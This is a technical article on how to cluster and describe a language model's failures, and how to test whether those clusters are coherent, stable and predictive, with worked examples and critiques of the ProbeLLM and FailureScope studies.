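# Checking that clusters of language model failures are coherent, stable and predictive

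## How failure clusters are found and what is claimed for them

Failure clustering is a way of studying a language model's mistakes in groups. An analyst collects inputs on which the model gave a wrong or unacceptable answer, runs a program that groups similar cases, and has a second language model write a short description of each group, such as "fails at converting times between time zones". A benchmark score shows a developer how often a model fails, and the described groups should also show where it fails and, ideally, what to repair. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions) that leaves no report behind. The computation may have been too hard, or the agent may have stopped before saving the file. The outcome looks the same in both cases, but the repairs are very different.

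The method comes from cluster analysis, the branch of statistics that sorts unlabelled objects into groups of similar members. A long-standing difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as similar, and different decisions produce different groups from the same data.

In an invented example, an assistant has answered 10,000 logged prompts. A judge model, which is a language model that decides whether an output is a failure, flags 1,000 of the answers. A clustering program then sorts these failures into 20 clusters. One cluster has 50 members and the description "converting times between time zones"; the log holds 200 prompts of that kind. Another has 40 members and the description "counting items in long lists". A developer who reads these descriptions will probably conclude that the assistant is bad at time zones and bad at counting. That conclusion depends on several steps, each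 of which involves choice or chance.

### Collecting, judging and embedding

The inputs can come from a log of real use, a benchmark, or a program that writes new test questions. The source limits which clusters can be found, since a log without time-zone prompts cannot yield a time-zone cluster. A log is also a sample of use, so some small clusters might not form again in next week's prompts.

A judge model then marks each output as a pass or a failure. It can compare the output with a reference answer if one exists, but most logs have none, so it usually has to work out what a good answer would have been. The analyst sets the standard in the judge's instructions, so a converted time with the right hour but the wrong date may pass under one wording and fail under another. The same judge can also return different verdicts on the same answer, because language models usually choose their words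 by a random draw.

The analyst must also decide which text to count as failed. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) clustered individual sentences from worked solutions and counted every sentence as part of a failed process if the solution's final answer was wrong. The paper justifies this by arguing that one error invalidates the whole chain. Under this rule, a correct sentence in a wrong solution still counts against the kind of reasoning it belongs to.

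Clustering programs work on numbers, so the analyst next turns each flagged failure into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that represents the text. Similar texts get similar lists. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, so the program can find similar failures by looking for points that lie close together.

The choice of what to embed probably matters more than any later step. Embedding the prompt alone groups failures by topic, so a forgotten daylight-saving change and a refusal to answer can end up side by side because both prompts mention Tokyo. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of language models, instead had GPT-4o mini describe what went wrong in each failed run, without giving it a list of possible failure types, and collected 700 such accounts. It then turned them into vectors with TF-IDF, which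 counts words and word pairs and gives less weight to common ones. TF-IDF does not account for synonyms, so two accounts of the same error in different words can land far apart. *FailureScope* (2026) represented each task mainly by which of 18 models failed on it, and found that on 1,253 hard tasks this pattern organised the failures better than the wording of the tasks did. With this method, two tasks on unrelated subjects can be neighbours because the same models get both wrong.

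### Grouping the points

The simplest of the common grouping methods is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The program places k centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster. The quantity it pushes down is the total squared distance from points to centres,

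$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_i}\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2,$$

where $C_i$ is a cluster and $\mu_i$ its centre. No round can raise this total, so the process stops, but it may stop at a grouping that small changes cannot improve and a different start would have beaten. The start is random. Most implementations spread the first centres apart and let the analyst try several starts and keep the lowest total. The total gives no direct help in choosing k, because it can always fall further as k grows, down to zero when every failure is a cluster of its own. And k-means gives every point a cluster. If the invented log contains one garbled answer unlike any other, k-means must still put it in one of the 20.

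HDBSCAN, an algorithm by Campello, Moulavi and Sander, looks for dense regions and may leave points out. The hdbscan documentation's *How HDBSCAN Works* compares the dense regions to islands in a sparse sea. For each point the program first measures the core distance, the distance to the point's kth nearest neighbour. (This k is a number of neighbours and has nothing to do with the k of k-means.) It then replaces the distance between two points a and b with the mutual reachability distance,

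$$\max\{\mathrm{core}_k(a),\ \mathrm{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}.$$

Two points 0.3 apart, with core distances of 0.2 and 0.5, now count as 0.5 apart. Points in dense regions keep their old distances, while isolated points end up farther from all the others, so a stray point is less likely to connect two clusters.

Next the program in effect links all the points and cuts the links from longest to shortest, which divides the points into smaller and smaller groups. If a cut separates fewer points than the minimum cluster size the analyst set, the program treats the cluster as continuing without them. If both parts reach the minimum, it records a split. The program favours the clusters that persist longest as $\lambda = 1/\text{distance}$ increases. A cluster's stability is the sum, over its points, of the $\lambda$ at which the point left minus the $\lambda$ at which the cluster appeared.

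Suppose ten points separate from the rest at distance 0.5 ($\lambda = 2$) and split into two groups of five at distance 0.4 ($\lambda = 2.5$), and both groups hold together until distance 0.25 ($\lambda = 4$). The ten points have a stability of 10 × 0.5 = 5. Each group of five has a stability of 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. The two groups total 15, which is more than 5, so HDBSCAN reports two clusters. With a minimum cluster size of six, it would ignore the split and report one cluster of ten. HDBSCAN labels points outside every chosen cluster as noise. It needs no random start, so randomness in its results comes mostly from its input.

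That randomness often comes from UMAP, which *UMAP* (2018) introduced as a method for reducing data with many dimensions to a few while preserving its relevant structure. Roughly, it links each point to its nearest neighbours, then searches for an arrangement in few dimensions that keeps linked points together. Analysts run it before HDBSCAN because points in a space with very many dimensions are so spread out that few regions look dense.

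The UMAP documentation's *Using UMAP for Clustering* shows how much UMAP can improve clustering on a standard set of images of handwritten digits. k-means, given the correct number of clusters (ten), scored 0.37 for agreement with the true digits, on a scale where a random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. After a simpler method had reduced the images to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN grouped the images it clustered almost perfectly, but it clustered only 17% of them. After UMAP had reduced the images to two dimensions, HDBSCAN with the same settings clustered over 99% of them and scored 0.92 on the whole set.

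Despite this large gain, the same page calls the practice controversial. UMAP does not fully preserve density, which HDBSCAN measures, and it can split one real group into several. The analyst also has to choose the number of neighbours, the number of dimensions and how tightly points may pack. The UMAP documentation's *UMAP API Guide* gives defaults of 15 neighbours and two dimensions, but the digits demonstration used 30 neighbours because small values tend to produce fine clusters out of noise. Such choices can be checked against the true digits in the demonstration, but language model failures have no true labels, so it is easy to mistake settings that produce pleasing clusters for correct ones. The UMAP documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions* says UMAP's output can be clustered "with care", but advises against using k-means, which suits round clusters, because UMAP often produces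 other shapes.

UMAP also uses random numbers, so two runs on the same data can differ. The UMAP documentation's *UMAP Reproducibility* page says that users must set a seed, the number that fixes the random choices, to get the same result twice, and that runs on several processor threads cannot be repeated exactly. It quotes Vito Zanotelli's remark that setting a seed "is like signing a waiver", because the analyst is vouching for having tested that the conclusions do not depend on the random choices. Not all published pipelines use UMAP. *FailureScope* ran it before HDBSCAN, while *Systematic Diagnosis* applied HDBSCAN directly to the full embeddings.

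### ProbeLLM, from failures to descriptions

ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole procedure without a log. It starts from questions in five public benchmarks and has a language model write new ones, with 100 trials per benchmark, or 500 for each tested model. A tree search divides the trials between two strategies, one that looks for topics not yet covered and one that writes close variants of a question already in the tree. The model that writes the questions can search the web and run Python code to establish a reference answer, and GPT-5.2 then judges the tested model's answer against it.

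For each failure, an LLM (GPT-5.2 again) describes how the answer departs from the reference. ProbeLLM embeds this description and the question as one text, so that closeness in the resulting "failure-aware" embedding reflects both how the model failed and what the question was about. HDBSCAN then clusters the embeddings. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it found 11 clusters with an average of 13.55 members, about 150 failures in total, and labelled the other 50.5% of failures as noise. The lowest noise rate that Huang, Jiang and colleagues list for any model is 31.7%, for Grok 4.1 Fast. Noise points are still failures, so a list of ProbeLLM's failure modes can leave out a third to a half of the failures.

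The search probably affects the grouping. Its second strategy generates variants of a question to collect more failures nearby, and HDBSCAN then groups failures that lie close together. Some of the density HDBSCAN finds may therefore come from where the search ran more trials. In a log of real use, density at least reflects what people ask.

ProbeLLM gives a model all the failures in a small cluster to describe, but only a selection from a larger one. The selection includes a few failures (three, for example) closest to the cluster's average position, because these should show the common error. It also includes failures at the cluster's edge, each paired with the nearest question that the tested model answered correctly. Without these correct answers, the describing model tends to overstate how far the weakness extends. In the invented example, it might describe fifty failed time conversions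 as "converting times between time zones". Given a correct conversion from London to Paris beside a failed one from Auckland to Honolulu, it could write a narrower description about conversions that change the date.

A description that a model wrote from a few failures in a group may not fit the others. ProbeAgent, the successor for agents, adds a check in which a language model compares the description with every failure in the group and with the nearest failures outside it. The group stays unresolved unless the description covers every failure in the group and none of the nearby ones outside it. The model that does the checking also wrote the description, which weakens the check somewhat.

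Wording rules for the model that names the clusters also affect the result. *The Collaboration Tax* found sixteen themes with k-means and barred the naming model from using generic words such as "verification", "communicate" and "format", so that the names would be specific. Clustering can also be skipped, and *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compared the embedding-based method with giving GPT-4o all the mishandled cases and asking what they had in common. Lists of categories that a model writes directly have their own stability problems, though.

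### Cluster, description and category

People use "failure mode" or "weakness" for three different things: a cluster, its description, and the category it describes. In the invented example, the cluster is a set of 50 flagged failures, and its description is the phrase "converting times between time zones". The category is everything that phrase applies to, which includes all 200 such prompts in the log and any that people ask in the future. At least 150 of the 200 prompts are outside the cluster. The judge model may have passed the answers to these prompts, or it may have flagged some that the clustering program then put elsewhere. The cluster may also contain failures that the phrase does not fit.

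Both meanings appear in the ProbeLLM paper. In the main text, a failure mode is a subset of the failures collected. In an appendix, it is a connected region of the input space where the average probability of failure exceeds some threshold, which is much closer to a category with a prediction attached. Huang, Jiang and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. If every input near a known failure fails with probability at least $p_{min}$, then n independent variants will include at least one more failure with probability at least $1-(1-p_{min})^n$. In the proof, that one failure counts as confirmation of the mode. The algebra is sound, but this standard of confirmation is very low. In the invented log, the judge flags 10% of all answers, so 20 prompts drawn at random will include at least one flagged failure with probability $1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$, whether or not the assistant has any particular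 weakness.

In ProbeAgent, Huang, Ma and colleagues define a failure mode as a description, the failures that support it, and similar failures that it must exclude. Discovery puts each failure in exactly one group, but a new failure can match several descriptions or none.

Another difficulty is that many cluster descriptions name an error, such as "stops after computing without delivering the required file". A task cannot be assigned to such a cluster until the agent has run, and every run assigned to it has failed by definition, so the cluster's failure rate is meaningless. A description such as "converting times between time zones" applies to a prompt before the assistant answers it, so the assistant can succeed or fail on the prompts it covers. ProbeAgent addresses this problem by recording a trigger for each failure, which is the condition in the task under which the error arises. A new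 task can contain the trigger whether or not the agent then fails.

### Five claims in one line

A report that reads "converting times between time zones: 50 failures" asks its reader to accept five separate things.

One claim is that the flagged items are true failures, meaning that the 50 answers are wrong by the stated standard. So far, only a judge model has labeled them wrong.

Calling a group of failures a cluster also implies that its members share something, and they must share more than a subject for the cluster to help a developer. If fifty answers all apply the wrong time zone offset, the developer can look for one cause. The description "mentions time zones" could fit fifty answers that go wrong in a dozen different ways, which would leave no single cause to look for.

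The grouping should also recur when the clustering is rerun with another seed, another sample of the log, a slightly different minimum cluster size or another embedding model. If any of these changes breaks the time-zone cluster up into three others, the count of 50 depends on one particular run and is weak evidence about the assistant.

Two engineers given a cluster's description and a set of new prompts should also pick out largely the same prompts as members of the cluster. "Time zones" is fairly clear, but they could still disagree over a prompt about flight durations, and "long lists" leaves the length undefined.

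The last claim is that new members of the category fail unusually often. A developer who spends a month on time zones is relying on this claim. If the phrase fits all 50 failures in the cluster, the failure rate in the log is 50 in 200, or 25%, compared with 10% overall. But that rate comes from the same data that produced the cluster, which tends to inflate it.

The last claim can be false even if the other four are true. Suppose the invented log had held 500 time-zone prompts instead of 200. The 50 flagged failures would then give a failure rate of 10%, the same as the average. An embedding of the prompts would probably still have grouped these failures into a cluster, because they share a topic. The failures could all be real and share an error, the cluster could reappear under every seed, and any two engineers could agree on its members, even though the assistant was no worse at time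 zones than it was on average.

The judge model can also create a false cluster. If it makes consistent errors about daylight-saving time, it will mark correct answers as failures, and these may form a tight cluster that returns on every run and has a clear description. New time-zone prompts would also be marked as failures at a high rate, as long as the same judge graded them.

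## Coherence: whether the members of a cluster share a way of failing

A cluster is coherent if its members have something in common that most other failures lack. If the whole log is in English, for example, a cluster isn't coherent just because all its prompts are in English. The members may share the topic of their inputs or the error the model made, and a cluster can have one without the other.

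The 50 time-zone failures in the invented example share a topic, but they might go wrong in one way or in several. The same error can also occur in several topics. For example, an assistant that drops the last step of a long instruction will do so with recipes, contracts and time conversions, and clustering the prompts by their embeddings would spread these failures over many clusters.

Huang and colleagues define a failure mode by its error and include an account of the error in their embeddings, but two of the clusters they print suggest that the grouping still depended heavily on topic. One contains faulty database designs. In its example, the tested model kept an author column in its table of books although it had also created separate tables for authors, and it wrote validity rules in a form that standard SQL does not allow. These mistakes need different repairs but share the topic of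 database design. The model that described the cluster attributed its mistakes to the copying of familiar templates, but it inferred that cause from the outputs. The other cluster concerns 32-bit arithmetic, and its description covers both off-by-one rotations and mishandled carries.

Whether a shared topic is enough depends on the intended repair. Connecting the assistant to a time-zone calculator will fix most conversion errors at once, so a developer who plans to do that hardly needs to know which error is common. The developer does need to know when looking for one bad instruction or one batch of bad training data.

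### The silhouette

The usual numerical measure of coherence is the silhouette, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced as a graphical aid for judging clusters. For a failure $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Let $b_i$ be its average distance to the members of another cluster, taking whichever cluster makes this average smallest. Then

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,\,b_i)}.$$

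A failure's silhouette value lies between −1 and 1. It is near 1 for a failure that is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, about 0 for one on the border between clusters, and negative for one that is closer on average to another cluster. The silhouette of a whole clustering is usually the mean over all its points.

Suppose a one-dimensional embedding places eight failures on a line. Four concern time zones. In two of these the model ignores daylight-saving time (positions 0 and 1), and in the other two it gives the wrong date (4 and 5). The remaining four concern counting. In two the model skips an item (20 and 21), and in two it counts an item twice (24 and 25). Grouping the failures by error gives four clusters of two. For the failure at position 1, the average distance within its cluster is 1 and the average distance to the nearest other cluster is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, so its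 silhouette is (3.5 − 1)/3.5 ≈ 0.71. The mean silhouette over all eight failures is 0.75.

Grouping by topic gives two clusters of four. The failure at position 1 now has an average distance of (1 + 3 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.67 within its cluster and 21.5 to the other cluster, so its score is 0.88. The mean score over all eight failures is 0.85. The topic grouping scores higher, even though each cluster mixes two kinds of error, because the topics are so far apart.

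A common way to choose the number of clusters is to compare silhouettes. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025), for instance, runs k-means on embedding spaces with 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 clusters and keeps the number with the highest silhouette. This is a reasonable way to describe the shape of a space, but it picks the number at which the points separate most cleanly, and in an embedding of failures the cleanest separation may well be between broad subjects rather than ways of failing.

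Silhouettes from different embeddings are even harder to compare, because the distances mean different things. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the silhouette unchanged, but other changes to the distance measure can change it. For example, if embeddings have length 1 and every Euclidean distance is 0.8 within clusters and 1.0 between them, the silhouette is 0.2/1.0 = 0.20. Many programs use cosine distance, which for these embeddings is half the square of the Euclidean distance. The two distances become 0.32 and 0.50, and the silhouette rises to 0.36 with the same points in the same clusters. Distances in high-dimensional spaces also tend to be alike, which pushes $a$ and $b$ together and the silhouette towards 0. UMAP pulls neighbours together, so the silhouette will usually be higher after UMAP than before it.

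The silhouette also assumes compact, well-separated clusters, as *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (2024) notes. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) adds that cluster shape, uneven density and, above all, unequal cluster sizes can distort the total. HDBSCAN can produce long or curved clusters, which may score badly even if every member belongs. To see the effect of size, suppose one cluster of 300 failures has an average silhouette of 0.5 and ten clusters of 20 failures each have an average of 0. The mean is 0.30 over all 500 failures but 0.05 over the 11 clusters. Reporting only the first figure would hide the lack of separation in ten of the clusters.

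A silhouette score, even when computed correctly, measures only how the failures are arranged in the embedding. If the embedding places two unrelated errors close together because both descriptions contain the phrase "fails to follow the constraint", the clustering program will group them and the silhouette score will support the grouping, because the score uses the same distances as the clustering.

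### What FailureScope measured

*FailureScope* is a good case for seeing what a silhouette can support, because it reports one that looks poor and defends it with a statistical test. Its 1,253 hard tasks are those, out of 2,664 from six benchmarks, that at least one of four frontier models failed. Each task got two vectors, both scaled to length 1: an embedding of its text and a list of 18 numbers recording which models passed. The method multiplies the text vector by 0.1 and the pass/fail vector by 0.9 and joins them, so the squared distance between two tasks is

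$$0.01\,d_{\text{text}}^2+0.81\,d_{\text{pass/fail}}^2.$$

A difference in which models failed therefore counts 81 times as much toward the squared distance as an equal difference in wording. UMAP reduced the joined vectors to 30 dimensions, HDBSCAN clustered them with a minimum cluster size of 10, and GPT-5.4 named each cluster based on five of its tasks. After the method split one very large cluster in two, there were 25 clusters, with 3.0% of tasks left as noise and a silhouette score of 0.119.

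The tasks in each cluster share a list of models that fail on them, rather than a topic or an error. Most of the clusters (86.7%) contain tasks from more than one benchmark, and some mix general knowledge tasks with programming exercises. *FailureScope* presents this as a strength because it reveals a connection that the tasks' wording hides. But the connection may be weak. When GPT-5.4-nano checked tasks from an earlier version with 15 clusters, it judged that only 54.7% fitted the name of their cluster. The figure was 93.3% for arithmetic clusters and 30.0% for the parts of the very large cluster.

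Grading errors can also give tasks the same failure pattern. *FailureScope* used 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. At least one frontier model failed each of 491 tasks, and the models disagreed on only 38 of those, so they presumably all failed the rest. On HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, at least one frontier model failed each of just 29 of the 164 tasks. Models that solve most of HumanEval should not fail nearly all of MBPP, so a fault in the program that checked the answers seems a likelier explanation than a weakness in basic Python. Such a fault would give hundreds of tasks almost the same pattern, and the clustering would group them together.

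The silhouette depends heavily on how missing results are filled in. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the benchmarks, so 55.2% of the pass/fail entries were missing. Filling each gap with the model's average pass rate gave the silhouette of 0.119. Filling the gaps with zeros gave 0.774, and filling them with each task's average gave 0.775, both with ten clusters. The recorded results were the same each time, so the sixfold rise came entirely from the filled-in values.

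### The permutation test

A silhouette of 0.119 is modest, as *FailureScope* acknowledges, but the paper uses a permutation test to argue that it still reflects real structure. A permutation test compares a result with what the same calculation gives on data scrambled to remove the structure in question. The distribution of results on scrambled data is called the null distribution, or null.

The test shuffled each model's column of passes and failures among the 1,253 tasks, independently of the other columns. This kept each model's overall pass rate but removed any tendency of models to fail on the same tasks. The program then rebuilt the joined vectors and recalculated the silhouette, repeating the whole procedure 1,000 times. The shuffled data gave a mean silhouette of −0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.011. The real value of 0.140 was about 20 standard deviations higher, and no shuffle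 came near it. This value differs from the earlier one because the test used a rerun of the clustering that had produced 23 clusters instead of 25.

The weak point is that the program never clustered the scrambled data. It kept the cluster labels from the real data and measured how well they fit each scrambled version. HDBSCAN had chosen those labels to fit the real data, so they were bound to fit it better than the scrambled versions.

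A permutation test can report significant clusters in data that has none if it keeps the fitted labels fixed. For example, six failures at positions 1 to 6 on a line are evenly spaced, so they form no clusters. k-means with k = 2 still divides them into 1–3 and 4–6, with a silhouette of 0.51. If the labels stay fixed while the positions are shuffled, the ten possible ways to split the positions into two groups of three are equally likely. Their silhouettes average 0.01, and the fitted grouping has the highest. With a few hundred points, practically no shuffle would match the fitted labels, and the test would give a very small p-value even though the data has no clusters. If k-means runs again after every shuffle, it finds 1–3 and 4–6 each time, so every shuffle has a silhouette of 0.51 and the observed value is not significant.

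*FailureScope*'s null is below zero, probably for a similar mechanical reason. When the labels have nothing to do with the data, a task is about equally far from every cluster, including its own. But $b$ is the smallest of 22 similar averages, so it will usually be a little below $a$.

A sound version would rerun UMAP and HDBSCAN on each scrambled data set and record the silhouette of the resulting clusters. This would test whether the procedure gets higher silhouettes from the real results than from models that fail independently of one another. The observed 0.140 would be good evidence of structure if the reruns typically gave 0.03, but not if they gave 0.13, because independent failures would then score nearly as high. The published figures do not show which is closer to the truth. *FailureScope* justifies the fixed labels by the computation that 1,000 reruns would need and adds that reruns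 would not change the conclusion, but it reports none. Only 99 reruns would be enough for a p-value of 1/100 if the real silhouette beat them all, and clustering 1,253 points takes little computation.

The reruns would also need to repeat the search for settings, with the same number of attempts for each scrambled data set. *FailureScope* tried six mixtures of text and pass/fail vectors and several minimum cluster sizes, and reports choosing by silhouette, although a different mixture scored 0.28. The analyst should also record the number of clusters and the share of noise in each rerun, because a silhouette from 8 clusters can't be compared fairly with one from 23.

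Even if the null were rerun, the shuffling would still be a problem. Some tasks are harder than others, so models tend to fail together whether or not there are distinct kinds of failure. Shuffling each column separately removes that tendency too, so the test can succeed merely because difficulty varies. It also scatters the filled-in values, which in the real data occur in blocks because whole benchmarks were missing. A stricter shuffle repeatedly takes two tasks and two models, where the first model failed only the first of the two tasks and the second model failed only the second, and swaps the models' outcomes. After thousands of swaps, each model has the same number of failures as before and each task has the same number of failing models, but which models fail on which tasks is otherwise random. If the swaps use only recorded results, the missing results stay where they were. Clusters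 that beat this null would reflect specific weaknesses that groups of models share, which is closer to what *FailureScope* claims.

### A silhouette of 0.92

The same paper reports a much higher silhouette, 0.92, for 363 conversations with several turns, but this may be because the method reduced each conversation to very little data. Five models attempted each conversation five times, and the method recorded a pass if a model succeeded at least half the time. It left out the text embedding, so each conversation became a list of five passes or failures, and only 32 such lists are possible.

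Conversations with identical lists are at distance 0 from each other, so every member of a cluster of identical lists has $a = 0$, a positive $b$ and a silhouette of exactly 1, whatever the conversations were about. The largest cluster holds 162 conversations that every model failed, and another holds 42 that every model passed. HDBSCAN left about 26% of the conversations as noise and put 267 in clusters, 204 of them in these two. If the silhouette covers only the clustered conversations, as is usual, these two clusters contribute 204/267 ≈ 0.76 of the 0.92.

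Most of the 162 conversations also have the greatest depth (number of turns) in the collection. Depth was not a clustering input, so its match with the cluster is better evidence than a silhouette. But the collection has only 96 conversations of that depth, so at least 66 members are shorter. The cluster also spans skills as different as resolving ambiguity and keeping to a format. Knowing that models struggle with long conversations is useful, but it does not explain what goes wrong in them.

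*FailureScope* warns that its silhouette scores are not directly comparable across its data sets, which differ in the number of clusters, the dimensions and the density of the pass/fail data. This is right, and for the same reason a score of 0.92 is not a sign of quality on its own.

### The intruder test

People can judge coherence without an embedding. In an intruder test, they see several members of one cluster and one outsider, in random order, and try to pick the outsider. If the members have nothing in common, people can only guess.

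Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised the test in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, which find groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents. Researchers had generally assumed that topics were meaningful, and had measured the models by how well they predicted unseen text. The test showed people the five most probable words of a topic and a sixth word from elsewhere. In the set *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, nearly everyone picks *apple*. A topic's score is the fraction of people who find the planted word, and guessing gives 1/6. Eight paid online workers judged each set, for three kinds of model trained on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia.

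The kind of model that was usually best at predicting unseen text generally did worst when people judged coherence, so a numerical measure of fit, such as the silhouette, can disagree with human judgement. People's wrong answers can also help when inspecting a single cluster, because a wrong answer they agree on identifies a member that does not belong. For example, one topic contained *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*, and seven of the eight workers picked *taxis*, which was in the topic, instead of the planted word.

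Huang and colleagues used the test on ProbeLLM's clusters. For each cluster, they showed annotators four of its failures and one failure from a different cluster. Five annotators (four doctoral students and one undergraduate in computer science) judged every set independently. They found the intruder with an accuracy of 0.933, compared with 0.2 for guessing. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.091 but not the number of clusters tested. A very small test could produce both figures. For example, each annotator might have judged six clusters, with three annotators finding every intruder and two missing one each, for 28 correct choices out of 30. Larger tests could produce the same figures, so this is only a guess at the size.

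The result is far above chance even at that size, and it does not depend on the embedding in the way a silhouette score does. However, it leaves out the many failures that HDBSCAN labelled as noise. More importantly, an intruder from another cluster is usually about another subject. If four failures concern database design and the fifth concerns 32-bit arithmetic, an annotator can find the intruder from the questions alone. Huang and colleagues matched intruders to the cluster "by topic difficulty when possible", which is ambiguous and does not ensure that the topic was the same.

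Easy intruders suited Chang and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a topic had a subject at all. They chose words with a low probability in the topic under test so that the intruder would not come from the same family of meanings. They suggested that one model may have done worst in the tests with people because its topics were correlated, so an intruder could come from a closely related topic. The difficulty of the test depends on where the intruder comes from, so an analyst can choose intruders that make the test measure something else.

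In the invented example, the analyst draws ten sets of four failures from the time-zone cluster, adds to each a failure from one of the other 19 clusters, and asks three people to find the intruder in each set. They find it in 27 of 30 judgements, compared with about 6 expected from guessing. The cluster passes the test, and its members clearly have something in common. But most of the intruders come from different kinds of request, such as counting the names in a list, so people could spot them without comparing the errors. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the 50 answers go wrong in the same way.

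### Intruders with the same topic and a different error

To test for a shared error, the analyst has to hold the topic fixed. The intruder should be another failed time-zone conversion that went wrong differently, and it should resemble the members in length, format and difficulty. Such failures may be hard to find outside the cluster, because a clustering that follows topics will already have put most time-zone failures in it. To find one, the analyst can ask someone who has not seen the clusters or their descriptions to note, for each time-zone failure in the log, the first step at which the answer went wrong. If most members ignore daylight-saving time, any time-zone failure with a different note can be the intruder, whichever cluster it came from.

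The judges then need to see the prompt, the assistant's answer and the correct answer, and should be told to pick the answer that went wrong in a different way. If told to pick the one that "does not belong", they may judge by subject or style instead. They also need enough knowledge to follow the error. Chang and colleagues removed proper names from their texts because early trials had demanded too much general knowledge, and the problem is worse with failures in 32-bit arithmetic, where a judge who cannot follow the calculation can only sort by appearance.

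People can still identify the intruder from its prompt alone if, say, the members all ask about flights and the intruder asks about a meeting. A second group of people should therefore see the prompts without the answers. If they find the intruder as often as the first group, the errors did not help the first group and the test has measured topic again. The more the first group outperforms the second, the stronger the evidence for a shared error.

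The four members should be a random draw from the cluster. Failures near the cluster's centre resemble each other more than the rest do, and a test that uses them will make the whole cluster look more uniform than it is. Random draws make the test demanding. Suppose 40 of the 50 members ignore daylight-saving time and the other 10 contain assorted slips. The chance that four random members all share the main error is

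$$\frac{40\cdot 39\cdot 38\cdot 37}{50\cdot 49\cdot 48\cdot 47}\approx 0.40.$$

If four out of five members of a cluster share an error, about 60% of the sets contain an oddity besides the planted one, and a careful judge may pick it. Such a cluster could score 15 out of 30, which would be poor in the ordinary test. Guessing yields 11 or more out of 30 less than 3% of the time if the judgements are independent. Three people's judgements of the same set are not independent, so the analyst should add more sets instead of more judges. The analyst should also count how often people picked each genuine member, as with *taxis*, and reread the failures they picked. If these turn out to be the 10 assorted slips, the analyst can remove them and keep a smaller cluster with one error.

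Some clusters share an error but span several topics, such as failures that drop the last step of an instruction, and for these the design is reversed. The four members come from different subjects, and the intruder shares a subject with one of them but contains a different error. Anyone sorting by subject will pair the intruder with that member and choose wrongly, so a high score is hard to explain unless judges recognised the shared error. Huang and colleagues also invited their annotators to describe the mechanism that the four members shared, but they report no results for this. Asking the question would add little work and would help in both designs, because the answers show whether judges who find the intruder have recognised a subject ("time zones") or the error a developer would need to fix ("ignores daylight-saving time").

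## Stability across seeds, samples, settings and embeddings

In an intruder test, people judge a cluster as the program produced it. If the analyst in the invented example had used another seed, the program might have spread the 50 time-zone failures over three clusters, and the annotators would have judged different clusters. A cluster is stable if it reappears with mostly the same members after the analyst changes something that should not matter. The analyst can change the seed, the sample, the settings or the embedding, and each change tests a different part of the procedure.

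Changing the seed changes where k-means places its first centres or how UMAP arranges the points, so a cluster that vanishes under a new seed was an accident of one run. Resampling the failures shows whether a cluster depends on a few odd cases, because such a cluster will often disappear when some of them drop out. Changing a setting, such as the minimum cluster size, tests the analyst's choices, which often have no better justification than being the software's default. Changing the embedding shows whether a cluster depends on how one embedding represents similarity.

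Surviving a change later in this list is generally stronger evidence for a cluster. HDBSCAN applied directly to the embeddings has no random step, so all its clusters, including the bad ones, return under every seed. Changing the seed, sample or settings also leaves the original distances between failures the same. If an embedding puts all prompts that mention cities close together, a cluster of city prompts will probably survive all three changes. A cluster that returns under a different embedding is much harder to dismiss as an artifact of the first.

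The order of these tests is only rough. Clustering next week's log is a far harder test than clustering a new sample from the same 1,000 failures, and two embedding models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. A cluster can also fail the embedding test for a good reason. For example, an embedding of the prompts and an embedding of error descriptions should give different clusters, so the fair comparison is between embeddings meant to capture the same thing.

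### Comparing two whole groupings

Cluster labels are arbitrary, so cluster 7 in one run may be cluster 12 in another. The usual measures therefore compare runs by whether they put each pair of failures in the same cluster.

Suppose one run groups six failures into the clusters {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and another groups them into {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. Of the 15 possible pairs of failures, the first run puts 6 together, the second puts 7 together, and 4 are together in both. Both runs also keep the same 6 pairs apart, so they agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 0.67. This proportion is the Rand index. It overstates agreement, because any two groupings with many small clusters keep most pairs apart and so agree on them.

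The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. If the runs kept their cluster sizes but assigned members at random, they would share 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs on average. The index divides the excess over this number by the largest excess possible:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{4-2.8}{\tfrac12(6+7)-2.8}=\frac{1.2}{3.7}\approx 0.32.$$

Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0 on average. Two groupings can also score slightly below 0.

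*TriTopic* (Egger, 2026) puts the index at only about 0.72 between runs of standard topic-modelling programs. This figure is a rough guide at best, because Egger uses it to motivate a competing tool. The benchmark in the same preprint instead measures how much each program's scores against the documents' known labels vary across three seeds. BERTopic, which runs UMAP and then HDBSCAN, had a standard deviation of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks very steady.

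But two runs can have the same score with different clusters. Suppose the true groups of the six failures are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. One run finds {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}, and another finds {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}. Each has an adjusted Rand index of 0.32 with the truth. Only 3 pairs of failures are grouped together in both runs, and the index between the runs is −0.07, slightly worse than chance.

The number of clusters is an even weaker guide to stability. *FailureScope* reports 25 clusters in its main results and 23 in the rerun it used for its permutation test. That drop could mean that two small clusters dissolved while the rest stayed the same, or that most of the boundaries moved. *FailureScope* attributes the difference to HDBSCAN's sensitivity to its seed. That is unlikely, since HDBSCAN needs no random start and the pipeline fixed every seed at 42. Something else that changed between the runs,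 such as a software version, more likely caused the difference.

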